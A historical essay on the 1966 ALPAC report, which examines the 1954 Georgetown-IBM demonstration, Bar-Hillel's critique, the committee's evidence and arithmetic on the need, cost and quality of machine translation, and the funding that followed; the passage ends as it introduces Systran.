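# ALPAC and the 1966 Report That Turned US Funding Away from Machine Translation

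## What had machine translation promised, and why was ALPAC set up?

From 1964 to 1966, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a small group of scientists, advised three US government agencies on machine translation. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that there was no useful machine translation of general scientific text and no prospect of any soon. US government funding for the field shrank afterwards.

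In that finding, ALPAC counted as machine translation only a process that ran by program from a text in one language to a useful text in another, with no person translating or editing. Raw output is the machine's text before anyone edits it. Postediting is a person correcting that text, usually with the original at hand, and a service that relied on it fell outside the committee's definition. In machine-aided translation, a person translates and the computer helps, for example by printing a glossary for the document. Computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, is a science and need not produce any translations.

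### Why Russian, and why a machine

Most American research focused on translating Russian into English, for what Hutchins (2001), in *Machine translation over fifty years*, calls political and military reasons. The Soviet Union had become the adversary, and Washington was seriously worried about how little it knew of activities there. Soviet scientists also published a great deal. In a survey of physics papers in ALPAC's report, Russian accounted for 14 percent of the papers in *Physics Abstracts* and 24 percent in its Soviet counterpart, second only to English in both.

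Supporters of machine translation argued that human translators could not keep up. Oettinger (1963), a Harvard researcher who later sat on ALPAC, traced the demand to a belief that nations could not cope with the growing need to translate technical information. ALPAC came to doubt that belief.

The mathematician Warren Weaver started American research on machine translation with a memorandum of July 1949, which proposed using computers to translate. According to Hutchins, most participants in the first conference on the subject, held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in June 1952, expected that good translations would always need a human editor before or after the machine. Leon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had organised the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, arrived sceptical but left persuaded, and argued that the field needed a public demonstration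 to attract money.

### The demonstration of 7 January 1954

Dostert arranged the demonstration by approaching IBM, whose founder was an old friend. It took place at the company's New York headquarters, on an IBM 701 computer. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructs the system from its builders' accounts. The system had six rules and a dictionary of 250 items, counting stems and endings separately. Paul Garvin, a Georgetown linguist, did the linguistic work, and Peter Sheridan of IBM did the programming.

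Each dictionary entry gave one or two English equivalents and up to three code numbers. The first code selected a rule. The other two served as cues for which a neighbouring word's rule could search. One of the sentences the newspapers liked best shows the method at work:

*Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu.*

The program split the second word, *ugla*, into the stem *ugl-*, which could yield "coal" or "angle", and the ending *-a*. The stem carried code 121, which triggered a rule of choice: check the next item, take the first equivalent if it carries the cue 221 and the second if it carries 222. The ending *-a* carried 222, so the program chose "angle". (The ending *-ya* carried 221 and would have produced "coal".)

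The ending then triggered its own rule, which determined both its translation and the word order. The program looked back for the cue 23. If it found none, it took the first equivalent, here "of", and reversed the order of the two items, which gave "of angle". The same rule applied near the end of the sentence, where the ending *-u* on *radyiusu* could be translated as "to" or left out. The preposition *k*, which the program had just translated as "to", carried the cue 23, so the program printed nothing for the ending and kept the order unchanged. The full translation was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

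The method is ingenious but uses very little grammar. The codes did not mark nouns, verbs or adjectives, and the rules searched only the items next to the word being translated. Hutchins gives the example "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry". The Russian verb could be translated as "appears" or "constitutes", and the cue for choosing between them was attached to "compounds", which is not the verb's subject, so Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery".

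The choice of sentences made such tricks possible. Dostert and Garvin picked just over sixty, most of them short statements about organic chemistry and a dozen or so on general topics, and the dictionary contained only the words those sentences needed. There were no questions, negatives or compound sentences, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Members of the Georgetown group have always denied that the demonstration was deceptive, since the program did run and generate the translations. Hutchins largely accepts this for the chemistry sentences, because with more words in the dictionary the system could have handled others of the same pattern. The general sentences, however, depended on codes written for the demonstration. He calls the demonstration a showcase, not even a prototype, and faults ALPAC for later judging working systems against the sentences used in it.

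The publicity went well beyond what 250 items could support. IBM's press release, dated 8 January, quoted Dostert's forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" the electronic conversion of meaning might be achieved in important areas of several languages. The *Christian Science Monitor* repeated the forecast on 11 January. In the *New York Times* of 8 January, IBM's Cuthbert Hurd promised a special translating machine within three to five years. Dostert also told reporters that about 100 rules would cover 20,000 words. The *New York Herald Tribune* went further the same day, predicting that the machine would eventually handle "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework", an example Hutchins thinks the reporter probably invented.

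Dostert called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the Wright brothers' first flights, and cautioned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. The press release also noted, though few newspapers repeated it, that handling even this small part of the two languages had needed two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating a guided missile's flight.

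The 1954 demonstration succeeded in raising money. According to Hutchins, the CIA sent Georgetown about $400,000 over three years through the National Science Foundation, and nearly $1.5 million later. The enlarged Georgetown team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it. New groups formed elsewhere in the United States and in Europe, and reports of the demonstration also helped to prompt a Soviet programme.

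### Bar-Hillel's argument

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician whom MIT had hired in 1951 to survey the prospects for machine translation, grew increasingly irritated by this growth. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, put US spending in 1958 at about $1.5 million, with some 150 people at work. He recalled that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who had given the subject more than half of his time.

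His target was what he called fully automatic high-quality translation: output as good as an average qualified translator's, with no human help. Many groups still pursued it. He had attacked the aim in Bar-Hillel (1959), in *Report on the State of Machine Translation*, written for the Office of Naval Research, and the best-known version of the argument followed a year later as an appendix to his survey. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, reasoned as follows:

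1. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." John is very happy. Suppose that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing implement and an enclosure where small children play.
2. Anyone who knows English well picks the playpen at once. A translator has to pick too, because hardly any other language is likely to have one word for both.
3. The surrounding words do not settle the choice. Weaver had thought that a wide enough stretch of text always would, but that holds only for intelligent readers. A program that chooses the writing implement in "The pen was in the inkstand", because an inkstand is nearby, will choose it again in "The inkstand was in the pen", and be wrong.
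4. The reader relies on knowledge about the world: a toy box fits inside a playpen and does not fit inside a writing pen.
5. A computer has no such knowledge, and supplying it would take a universal encyclopedia, an idea Bar-Hillel called "utterly chimerical". The facts a person knows have no end, because people infer new ones. Someone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.
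6. As long as sentences like this turn up sometimes, a service that claims the quality of a qualified translator will need a posteditor.

The example is decisive against programs of the 1954 type, which checked neighbouring items for codes and held no information about the size of anything. It is much weaker as a proof that no machine could ever do the job. Nobody had a workable proposal in 1960, but Bar-Hillel concluded from this that "no existing or imaginable program" could succeed. His wording also wavers. In the survey he calls the goal unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether", while in the appendix he mostly speaks of the foreseeable future.

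Bar-Hillel admitted he had no idea how often sentences like this example occur. He was ready to assume that they are rare in certain scientific texts, the kind of material the agencies wanted translated. A less famous passage in the same appendix was probably worse news for the sponsors. He estimated that in a typical twenty-word sentence from a Russian scientific article, no existing method could safely reduce the number of words with several possible English translations below five or six. He wrote that people who thought the job was nearly done had forgotten that the last fifth would take many times the effort of the rest.

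He still supported machine translation, but he wanted researchers to stop pursuing a perfect system and build one in which a machine worked with a human posteditor. He thought this approach had a serious chance of becoming commercial within a few years.

Oettinger agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique and blamed "overzealous propagandists" on both sides of the Iron Curtain for planting the idea of full automation. Others objected to Bar-Hillel's standard of quality. In 1971 Lehmann and Stachowitz, in *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, reported to the US Air Force that quality has no absolute measure and depends on who is reading and for what purpose. This is partly right, since a physicist may get all he needs from a clumsy text. But it does not address the standard Bar-Hillel had set, which was the work of an average translator. Lehmann also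 had a stake in the question, since he ran a machine translation project.

A third reply concerns the encyclopedia. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) grants that the amount of real-world knowledge required is impractical, and offers methods that learn from large amounts of ordinary text instead. This approach has worked. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested 57 language models on picking the right sense of a word in its sentence. The best are now so accurate that mistakes in the answer key decide the rankings. The models chose from supplied senses, which is easier than open translation, but Bar-Hillel also gave his reader only two meanings of "pen" to choose from. He also said that the difficulty lay in determining the sense, which comes before translation proper. Translation does need knowledge of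 the world, as he argued, but he was wrong that no program could have it.

Results from translation itself are older and more mixed. In *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, translated ambiguous words better than the company's GPT-4o in a Chinese-English test. On the other two parts of the test, models like o1 did worse than ordinary models and sometimes invented content when the source sentence gave little context.

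### The committee

By the early 1960s the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had supported this work for about a decade. They formed the Joint Automatic Language Processing Group to coordinate it, and the group soon decided it needed outside technical advice. In October 1963 Leland Haworth, the foundation's director, asked the National Academy of Sciences on behalf of all three agencies to set up a committee. Frederick Seitz, the Academy's president, did so, and ALPAC first met in April 1964. The three agencies paid for the committee, which put its own cost at $59,000.

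John R. Pierce, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, chaired the committee. Its members included John B. Carroll, a psychologist at Harvard, and Alan Perlis, a computer scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Charles Hockett, a linguist at Cornell, resigned in December 1964, and Eric Hamp, a linguist at Chicago, joined two months later. The remaining two members had worked on machine translation themselves. David Hays of the RAND Corporation had worked on its Russian-English research, and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard had written the first doctoral thesis in the field. Hutchins (1996) notes in *ALPAC* that both had become disillusioned with the field's progress and had given up active work on it.

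So the committee's two experts had largely made up their minds, and nobody still building a translation system served on it. Active researchers did testify, among them Garvin, by then at the Bunker-Ramo Corporation, Gilbert King of Itek and Winfred Lehmann of the University of Texas. ALPAC's list of witnesses includes no one from Georgetown, although the report criticises Georgetown's results. R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, complained afterwards that the committee had never discussed the subject with the project's members.

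Pierce submitted the report on 20 August 1965, and an Academy committee on science policy reviewed it in March 1966. Pierce feared that readers would take it as a reason to cut off computational linguistics as well, so he then wrote a separate statement defending that field, which went to Seitz in July. The report came out in November 1966, twenty months after the last witnesses had appeared.

The way ALPAC framed its task strongly influenced its conclusions. According to the preface, an agency may support research in automatic language processing either because the field is intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to its mission, or because the research and development has "a clear promise" of cutting costs early, substantially improving performance or meeting an operational need. ALPAC judged that most of the money had been spent for the second, practical reason, and assessed machine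 translation on that basis. It therefore asked whether the government had a translation problem and whether a machine would solve it better or more cheaply than people could. So the report discusses human translators for its first eighteen pages, covering their numbers, pay, speed and prices, before it turns to machines.

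## Why did ALPAC judge machine translation a failure, and was its evidence sound?

ALPAC argued that the government already had enough translation, that machine translation was no cheaper than human translation, and that its output was hard to read. The evidence on quality is by far the strongest. The figures on need and cost are less reliable than the committee's confident wording suggests.

### Need

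The committee found no shortage of people to translate into English. Its best evidence came from the Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a Department of Commerce office that sent work to specialists translating part-time at home. JPRS had about 4,000 translators under contract, used some 300 of them in an average month, and could double its output at once. In Washington, 523 translators had registered with the US Employment Service. ALPAC also questioned 45 information facilities that had told Congress a lack of translators limited their work. Of the 25 that replied, nine clearly repeated the complaint. Seven of those nine blamed a lack of authorised posts, and only one facility said it lacked qualified people.

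The committee had met no intelligence organisation that wanted more money for human translators, and it suspected that the government translated too much. It cited a 1962 study in which referees for American journals judged translated Soviet articles. The referees would have accepted 31 percent of the articles from a physiology journal, 23 percent from a biophysics journal and 76 percent from a cancer journal. These mixed results are poor evidence that the government was translating too much.

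Government research administrators met in Washington on 24 January 1967, two months after the report came out, and disputed the reported surplus of translators. According to Titus's *The Nebulous Future of Machine Translation*, they objected that some of the 523 were freelances who could not take full-time posts, some were immigrants on visitors' visas, and some were bilingual people whom nobody had tested on technical documents. The Employment Service had searched hard for translators in 1964, but it later lacked the staff to do so, and its list shrank to a couple of dozen. One Air Force division advertised nationwide for two translators, found nobody and lost the posts.

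These objections show that the 523 cannot be treated as a count of people ready to translate physics. They barely weaken the JPRS figure, since JPRS had those translators under contract. But that figure doesn't establish how much scientific work JPRS could take on, because only about 35 percent of its output in fiscal 1964 was scientific or technical. ALPAC said JPRS could handle two and a half times the demand for Chinese translation, but gave no such figure for scientific Russian.

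Hutchins makes the broader complaint that the committee considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies, and ignored commerce, industry and every language pair except Russian into English. *Automatic Translation of Languages Since 1960* (Josselson, 1971) cites a similar criticism from a Soviet reviewer, who wrote that the findings might suit the United States but did not apply to the Soviet Union. ALPAC itself observed that English-speaking scientists need translations less than anyone else. The narrow scope was reasonable for advice to three American agencies, but it could not support a verdict on machine translation everywhere.

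### Cost

The main working system was at the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division (FTD) in Ohio, which had run a Russian-English service since February 1964. Its 43 staff, including posteditors, produced about 100,000 words a day. The consultants Arthur D. Little put the cost at $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for FTD's own translators and $33 for outside contractors. The service took 109 days on average to deliver a document, largely because of queues, postediting and production, while a contractor would have needed about 75 days for one of average length.

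ALPAC concluded that JPRS could do FTD's work for less than half the price, but it compared JPRS's price of $16 per 1,000 English words with FTD's figure of $36 per 1,000 Russian words. At the committee's own rate of 1.35 English words to each Russian word, JPRS charged $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words, or 60 percent of FTD's figure. JPRS was still much cheaper, and FTD's figure left out overhead.

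The committee also left out the consultants' conclusions. According to Josselson, who ran a machine translation project himself, they found FTD's output comparable to standard human translation for its purposes and judged the system technically and economically feasible. Zbigniew Pankowicz, who directed the Air Force's research on machine translation, accused the committee of concealing favourable data. The omission is a fault, but FTD's cost of $36 was competitive only with the figures of $40 and $33, not with $21.60.

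Skipping the posteditor would save most of the money, at the price of slower reading. ALPAC worked out when this would pay, with a short formula:

S = CH − CM − WN(TM − TH)

- S is the saving per 1,000 words from using raw output.
- CH is the cost of human translation, here JPRS's $21.60.
- CM is the cost of raw output, $7.63.
- W is what an hour of a reader's time costs, $10.00.
- N is the number of readers.
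- TM and TH are the hours it takes to read 1,000 words of machine and human translation, 0.16 and 0.08.

Raw output saves $13.97 per 1,000 words before anyone reads it, but each reader's extra reading time costs 80 cents. With 17 readers the saving falls to 37 cents, and with 18 it becomes a loss of 43 cents, though Hutchins gives the limit as 20. One agency routinely made 175 copies of about nine in ten of its translations. With 175 readers the loss is $126.03, which the committee miscalculated as $127.03.

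The committee assumed that every copy had a reader who read every word, although it had complained in the body of the report about translations with no definite reader. The assumption also conflicts with the rest of the calculation. ALPAC had imagined an agency with 50 analysts who each read 1,000 Russian words a day, or 11 million words a year over 220 working days. That total allows one reader per text. The committee then assumed 175 readers for each text in nine-tenths of that material, and calculated a loss of $1,257,597. The extra reading would take about 138,600 hours a year, but 50 analysts work a total of 88,000 (author's calculation). With one reader per text, raw output would have saved the agency about $145,000.

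The doubled reading time is doubtful too. It comes from an experiment that Carroll ran for the committee, reported in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966). His subjects read isolated sentences in random order, and the measured time included deciding on a score. *Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents* (Orr and Small, 1967) tested whole articles instead. ALPAC quoted the study's preliminary result that readers of raw machine output were 21 percent slower, but did not use it in the formula.

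Using it changes the answer a good deal (author's calculation). Orr and Small's published table shows that physics students needed 27.3 percent more time, which is a 21 percent loss of speed, so "21 percent slower" means 21 percent fewer words an hour. Each reader therefore costs about 21 cents, and the break-even point is 66 readers. If the phrase meant 21 percent more time, each reader would cost about 17 cents and the break-even point would be 83.

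Two other errors in the committee's arithmetic partly cancel out. It divided $12,000 by 220 and got $60 a day instead of $54.55, which makes readers look too expensive. It also used prices per 1,000 Russian words but reading times per 1,000 English words, which makes readers look too cheap. Correcting both errors lowers ALPAC's limit from 17 readers to 14, and the recalculated limit from about 65 to a little over 50.

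The recalculated figure probably makes machine translation look better than it was. Orr and Small's students spent part of their time answering questions, which were the same for every translation, so their reading alone probably slowed by more than 27 percent. They also understood less, which the formula leaves out. An analyst who draws the wrong conclusion from a bad translation may cost far more than 21 cents. On any of these figures, raw output was cheaper for a document with a handful of readers but more expensive for one that 175 people actually read. ALPAC accepted that it was cheaper for documents with few readers, but thought such documents were too rare to justify a computer facility.

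### Carroll's experiment

The committee relied mainly on Carroll, one of its own members, to judge the quality of machine translation. He drew 36 sentences at random from each of four passages in *Machine and Thought*, a Russian book on cybernetics, for a total of 144. Each sentence had six English translations, three by people and three by machines.

Eighteen of his raters were Harvard undergraduates who studied science and knew no Russian, and another 18 read Russian well. Every rater scored all 144 sentences in random order, but saw each sentence in only one of the six translations. The raters knew that machines had made some of the translations, but not which ones.

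Raters first scored intelligibility, from 1 for a hopeless sentence to 9 for one that read like ordinary text. To measure fidelity, Carroll had them gather what meaning they could from the translation, then read the original and score how much it added, from 0 to 9. A high score therefore meant a poor translation. Raters who didn't know Russian used a careful English version by two Harvard specialists in Slavic languages instead of the original.

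One sentence, which means "However, by no means every machine may be called an automaton", shows why he wanted both scores. The published human translation was "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton". Raters without Russian gave this 8.33 for intelligibility, but gave the original 5.67 for how much it added, because the translation had changed the meaning. One machine's version, "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine", was clumsier but closer in meaning, and scored 7.00 for intelligibility and 2.00 for what the original added.

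Cases like this were exceptions. Over all 144 sentences, the raters without Russian gave these average scores for intelligibility:

| Translation | Average, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Human, published | 8.30 |
| Human, dictated quickly | 8.21 |
| Human, dictated quickly, by another translator | 7.36 |
| Machine, program B | 5.72 |
| Machine, program A | 5.50 |
| Machine, program C | 4.73 |

At 5 on the scale, a reader gets the general idea "only after considerable study". All three human translations scored higher than all three machine translations on both intelligibility and fidelity, by margins too large to be due to chance, and the Russian readers' ratings showed the same gap. The average fidelity scores followed the average intelligibility scores almost exactly. However, the best machine-translated sentences scored higher than the worst human-translated ones.

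This is good evidence that machine output was worse, but weaker evidence that it was useless. Someone reading a whole article in their own field can often work out a bad sentence from the sentences around it, and Carroll had deliberately removed those.

### Readers, posteditors and editors

Orr and Small came closer to testing usefulness. They gave 384 graduate students complete articles in physics, earth sciences or electrical engineering, with multiple-choice questions between the pages. Each student read some articles in human translation, some in FTD's postedited version and some in its raw output. Specialists had corrected the human translations, so the study compared the machine versions with better than ordinary human work.

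In physics, students answered 83.6 percent of the questions correctly with human translations, 81.0 percent with postedited ones and 75.6 percent with raw machine output. ALPAC reported that comprehension was 29 percent lower with raw output than with human translations, which a reader could easily have taken to mean that students missed nearly a third of the content. In the published table, 29 percent is the fall in correct answers per ten minutes, which combines accuracy with speed. Accuracy alone fell by 9.5 percent in physics, 15.7 percent in earth sciences and 17.1 percent in electrical engineering.

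Orr and Small found raw output "surprisingly good" and wondered whether training people to read it might cost less than postediting. They may have overrated it. Students who guessed would get a quarter of the test questions right on average, and no group answered without reading the articles, so nobody knows how many questions the students could have answered from what they already knew.

The committee ran a small study of postediting. Twenty-three translators translated one excerpt from *Machine and Thought* and postedited a machine translation of another, averaging 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. But the four fastest translators slowed from 16.3 words a minute when translating to 10.4 when postediting, while the four slowest sped up from 5.3 to 8.5. ALPAC reported the slow group's gain as 37 percent because it divided the increase by their postediting speed. Relative to their translating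 speed, the gain was nearly 60 percent (author's calculation).

Eight of the translators found postediting harder than translating, eight found it easier, and most of the rest saw no difference. In the body of the report, the committee instead quoted at length a physicist who had found postediting as much work as translating from scratch. Hutchins reasonably objects that the committee stressed the negative side of an inconclusive result. The study does support the narrower conclusion that postediting wastes a good translator's time.

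The comparison of FTD with JPRS is the weakest of the tests. Six science editors and the owner of a translation agency ranked ten translations, five from each service, by how well they read. JPRS scored 2,350 points and FTD 1,500. But each translation was of a different text, so an editor might have preferred a paper on brucellosis to one on heat exchange. One of the five FTD items was an unedited draft by a human translator, and nearly every editor put it last.

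According to a significance test in the appendix that describes the ranking, a difference this large would occur by chance roughly 10 to 15 percent of the time, too often to conclude that the services differed. Without the human draft, the chance rises to between 19 and 29 percent (author's calculation). ALPAC left the test out of the body of the report, where it wrote that the editors had judged JPRS better and asked why the Air Force was paying more for worse translations.

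### Old data and satisfied readers

The committee also printed samples from four systems that had translated the same article on space biology. One system offered the reader a choice of words, such as "earth/land/soil". Another left many words in Russian. FTD's system turned "cells of different tissues" into "cages of different fabrics", because Russian uses one word for both cell and cage, and another for both tissue and fabric. Bar-Hillel had warned about this kind of ambiguity.

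ALPAC compared output from four later systems with sentences from the 1954 demonstration, which read better. Hutchins calls this comparison perhaps a major flaw, and adds that the committee did not mention that two of the four systems were still experimental. He is right that the comparison cannot measure progress. But the committee described the 1954 text as "simple, or selected" and the early results as "deceptively encouraging". It was warning readers not to be misled by the demonstration, and the comparison is fair for that purpose.

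Titus thought the report's basic weakness was the age of its data. The report's comparison of FTD and JPRS used nothing later than November 1964, and two of the four machine translations that the editors ranked were dated before FTD's service opened. The administrators said FTD had continually improved its system since then. But Titus gives no measurements of the improvement, so the results may have been outdated and still correct.

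The Atomic Energy Commission's laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was a more awkward case for the committee. Scientists there read raw output from a version of the Georgetown system. Josselson reports that they got a translation within a week, or overnight if it was urgent, while an outside agency took four to six weeks. Most users who gave an opinion were favourable. Friedrich Krollmann, who directed the West German armed forces' translation service, argued that machine translation serves to pass on essential information and human translation to provide a full translation. Oak Ridge's readers wanted the information quickly and tolerated the poor grammar.

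The evidence from Oak Ridge is thin, since nobody had rigorously compared its translations with human ones and it handled only about 200,000 words a year, roughly two days' work at FTD. But ALPAC's own formula makes raw output cheaper when a specialist wants one article soon, and Oak Ridge did not need a separate computer facility because its machine was used mainly for other work. The committee wrote that it knew of two unsatisfactory attempts to give analysts raw output, but named only FTD's. Some scientists at Oak Ridge were already using unedited output, so even by its own definition the committee went too far when it wrote that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text.

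## What did the report recommend, and what happened to the money and the research?

ALPAC's recommendations fill a single page and cover two areas. Neither includes building a practical machine translation system.

The committee wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science. This meant work on parsing (finding a sentence's grammatical structure), sentence generation, semantics, statistics and "experiments in translation, with machine aids or without". The committee said that experts in modern linguistics should assess the proposals, and that sponsors should not judge the work by any foreseeable use in translation.

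The committee also wanted to improve translation itself, and listed nine subjects for support:

1. practical ways to evaluate translations
2. ways to speed up human translation
3. the quality and cost of different sources of translations
4. how people use translations, so that nobody produces ones that go unread
5. delays, and how to remove them
6. the speed and cost of different kinds of machine-aided translation
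7. adapting existing machinery for editing and production
8. the translation process as a whole
9. reference works for translators, including glossaries first made for machine translation

ALPAC's recommendation on computational linguistics is on the same page as these nine items. Hutchins leaves it out and presents the nine as ALPAC's final recommendations, although he reports elsewhere in his article that ALPAC favoured basic research in the field. He then mistakenly explains Pierce's separate statement on computational linguistics as an attempt to fill a gap in the recommendations.

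ALPAC thought it wise to "press forward undaunted, in the name of science", provided nobody expected better practical translation soon. Titus went beyond the report's wording when he told his readers that it recommended withdrawing government support from machine translation. But Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy committee that reviewed the report, wrote in a covering letter of a "recommended reduction" in support for short-term goals in translation, so the sponsors almost certainly understood that the report favored cuts.

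Pierce estimated that the linguistics would cost $600,000 to $700,000 a year at each of four or five centres, or $2.5 to $3 million in all. He wrote that the work had to be large because small experiments had proved "seriously deceptive". He thought the National Science Foundation was the most reasonable source of funds. The three agencies together had been spending about $2 million a year on machine translation and related work (author's calculation), so Pierce was asking for more money than before, for a different purpose. Titus doubted there were enough computational linguists to staff the centres.

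ALPAC justified this partly by what machine translation had already done for linguistics. Ten years earlier, most linguists had believed that syntax was a matter of word order, endings, small words such as prepositions, and punctuation. They had also believed that most ordinary sentences had only one grammatical structure. When researchers gave computers reasonable grammars and had them print every structure those grammars allowed for a sentence, the results showed that the two beliefs could not both be true. "Time flies", for example, can be a remark about time or an order to measure the speed of flies.

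Some critics suspected a less scientific motive. The Encyclopedia of Library and Information Science's *Machine Translation* (1975) suggests that the committee had given up on machine translation and backed computational linguistics to preserve government funding for language research. The suspicion is reasonable, since Hays was a computational linguist and Oettinger had helped develop a parser.

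### The machine aids

ALPAC was more hopeful about computers that helped human translators, and it described two European systems already in use.

At the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, translators read an English text and underlined the words they wanted help with. An operator punched those words onto cards, usually leaving off their grammatical endings, and the computer printed a glossary with the German equivalents in the order of the text. The computer could produce three or four glossaries in about ten minutes.

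The agency tested the method with two translators and two texts. Each translator did one text with a glossary and the other with ordinary dictionaries and access to experts. It then repeated the test with two more translators and two new texts. Translators took 50 to 86 percent longer without the glossary, or 66 percent on average, and made a third fewer errors with it. The glossary therefore saved about 40 percent of a translator's time (author's calculation).

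Four translators are too few to give a precise figure, and the agency was testing its own system. But a saving of that size is plausible. J. A. Bachrach, who ran the terminology office of the European Coal and Steel Community in Luxembourg, estimated that translators spent at least a quarter of their time on terminology, and up to three quarters when a document was difficult.

In the more ambitious system at Bachrach's office, translators again underlined words, but the operator typed in the whole sentence. The computer searched its store for the sentences with the most similar wording and printed the terms in that context. It also stored each query, so good matches became more likely with use.

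*Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues, 2026) compares both systems to today's translation memories, which store past translations and retrieve similar ones for reuse. The comparison fits Luxembourg better than Mannheim, whose glossaries only listed terms. *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2014) dates the first commercial translation memories to the early 1990s, about 25 years after ALPAC wrote about these systems.

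### The money before 1966

ALPAC counted $19,806,696 of government spending over about a decade. The Department of Defense provided $11.9 million, the National Science Foundation $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million.

Hutchins thinks only $12 to $13 million of this paid for machine translation research in the United States. He excludes three conferences, ALPAC's own costs, a group in Cambridge, England, and Zellig Harris's linguistics project at the University of Pennsylvania, but these total less than $1.6 million. The rest of the reduction depends on his estimate that perhaps two thirds of the Air Force's money went on computer equipment. Excluding that equipment is debatable, because some of it was built for translation. Titus reports that IBM built four translation machines, partly with government money.

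The two largest sponsors had followed different courses. The table gives their spending in millions of dollars, with the Air Force by fiscal year and the foundation by date of grant (author's calculation from ALPAC's list):

| Year | Air Force | National Science Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 1957 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 1958 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 1959 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| 1960 | 1.40 | 0.41 |
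| 1961 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 1962 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 1963 | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| 1964 | 2.05 | 1.51 |
| 1965 | 0.68 | 0.54 (to June) |

Air Force spending fell by more than 60 percent between 1959 and 1962. It jumped in 1964, the year FTD's service opened, and dropped back in 1965. ALPAC does not explain the jump. The CIA's last listed funding for Georgetown ran to March 1963. The foundation's grants were still growing when the committee first met, so the foundation had the most to cut.

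Several projects had closed by then. According to Hutchins, those at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. *Machine Translation in North America* also lists the project at the University of California at Berkeley, which ended in 1964.

Such dates can mislead, because a group could give up translation and keep its grant. The foundation awarded Harvard $240,500 in June 1964, the year Harvard's translation project supposedly ended. According to the Encyclopedia of Library and Information Science, Harvard and MIT had turned to basic studies of language by the time of the report and saw machine translation as a distant goal. These laboratories were moving towards computational linguistics before ALPAC recommended it.

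### After the report

By March 1967, Titus reports, the foundation's Office of Science Information Service had dropped all direct support for machine translation. Grantees in computational linguistics would now deal with the Division of Social Sciences, which had funded linguistics for years. Some projects would run only to the end of the year, but a linguistics project at Pennsylvania had already won two more years of support. The science information office kept the task of improving translation, using machine aids where they proved practical. This was very close to what ALPAC had recommended.

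Other agencies changed much less at first. The Air Force, which had provided almost half of the $20 million, kept its programme largely unchanged. Work continued at IBM, Bunker-Ramo, RAND, Informatics and the University of Texas. Army officials reported little effect. The Navy was considering cuts, but Congress was pressing it to reduce all its research. The CIA was rumoured in Washington to agree with ALPAC, though nobody outside the agency knew whether it did. Even so, Defense officials who supported machine translation found it harder to justify to their superiors.

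Macdonald, the director of the Georgetown project, remained optimistic and told Titus that freely usable machine translation could be available in four or five years if a group as advanced as his received $150,000 a year, a quarter of what Pierce wanted for a single linguistics centre. Dostert had made a very similar forecast in 1954. There is no sign that anyone gave Georgetown the money, so nobody tested Macdonald's forecast.

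Some readers already found the Georgetown system usable. Bozena Dostert, Leon Dostert's wife, later surveyed users at Oak Ridge and at the Euratom laboratory in Ispra, Italy, who read its output unedited. According to the Encyclopedia of Library and Information Science, 92.4 percent rated the quality acceptable or good, and 96.1 percent had recommended machine translation to colleagues or would do so. They estimated that the machine output took twice as long to read as an English original, while a human translation took 32 percent longer than an original. Machine output therefore took about 50 percent longer to read than human translation (author's calculation), less than the doubling in ALPAC's cost formula. However, the survey came from a sympathetic researcher, and the users paid nothing for the translations.

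Over the following years, government support disappeared except for the Air Force's, according to the same encyclopedia. ALPAC was one cause, and the Department of Defense's deep cuts in basic research were another. Wayne State University kept its project going until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. Texas resumed work in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens.

In 1968 the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics dropped "Machine Translation" from its name and became the Association for Computational Linguistics. In *Later Years*, Slocum recalls that when Texas hired him to direct its project in January 1979, he was well trained in processing language by computer but knew "virtually nothing" about machine translation. He came to blame ALPAC for that gap in his knowledge.

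There seems to be no published total for US spending between 1966 and 1977. The next figure comes from *U.S. Government Support and Use of Machine Translation* by Pedtke (1997), an official at the Air Force unit that had once been FTD. He puts US research and development spending from 1978 to 1993 at $20 million, compared with about $70 million in Europe and $200 million in Japan. The US total averages about $1.25 million a year, down from some $2 million a year before the report, and inflation had greatly reduced what a dollar could buy. US funding therefore fell severely after ALPAC, but it did not end.

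### Systran

The Air Force's continued support mattered most for Systran, a system developed by Peter Toma, a Hungarian emigrant who had left the Georgetown project in 1962. One of the poor translations that ALPAC printed, with many words left in Russian, came from a company Toma had founded. Hutchins thinks a forerunner of Systran probably produced it.

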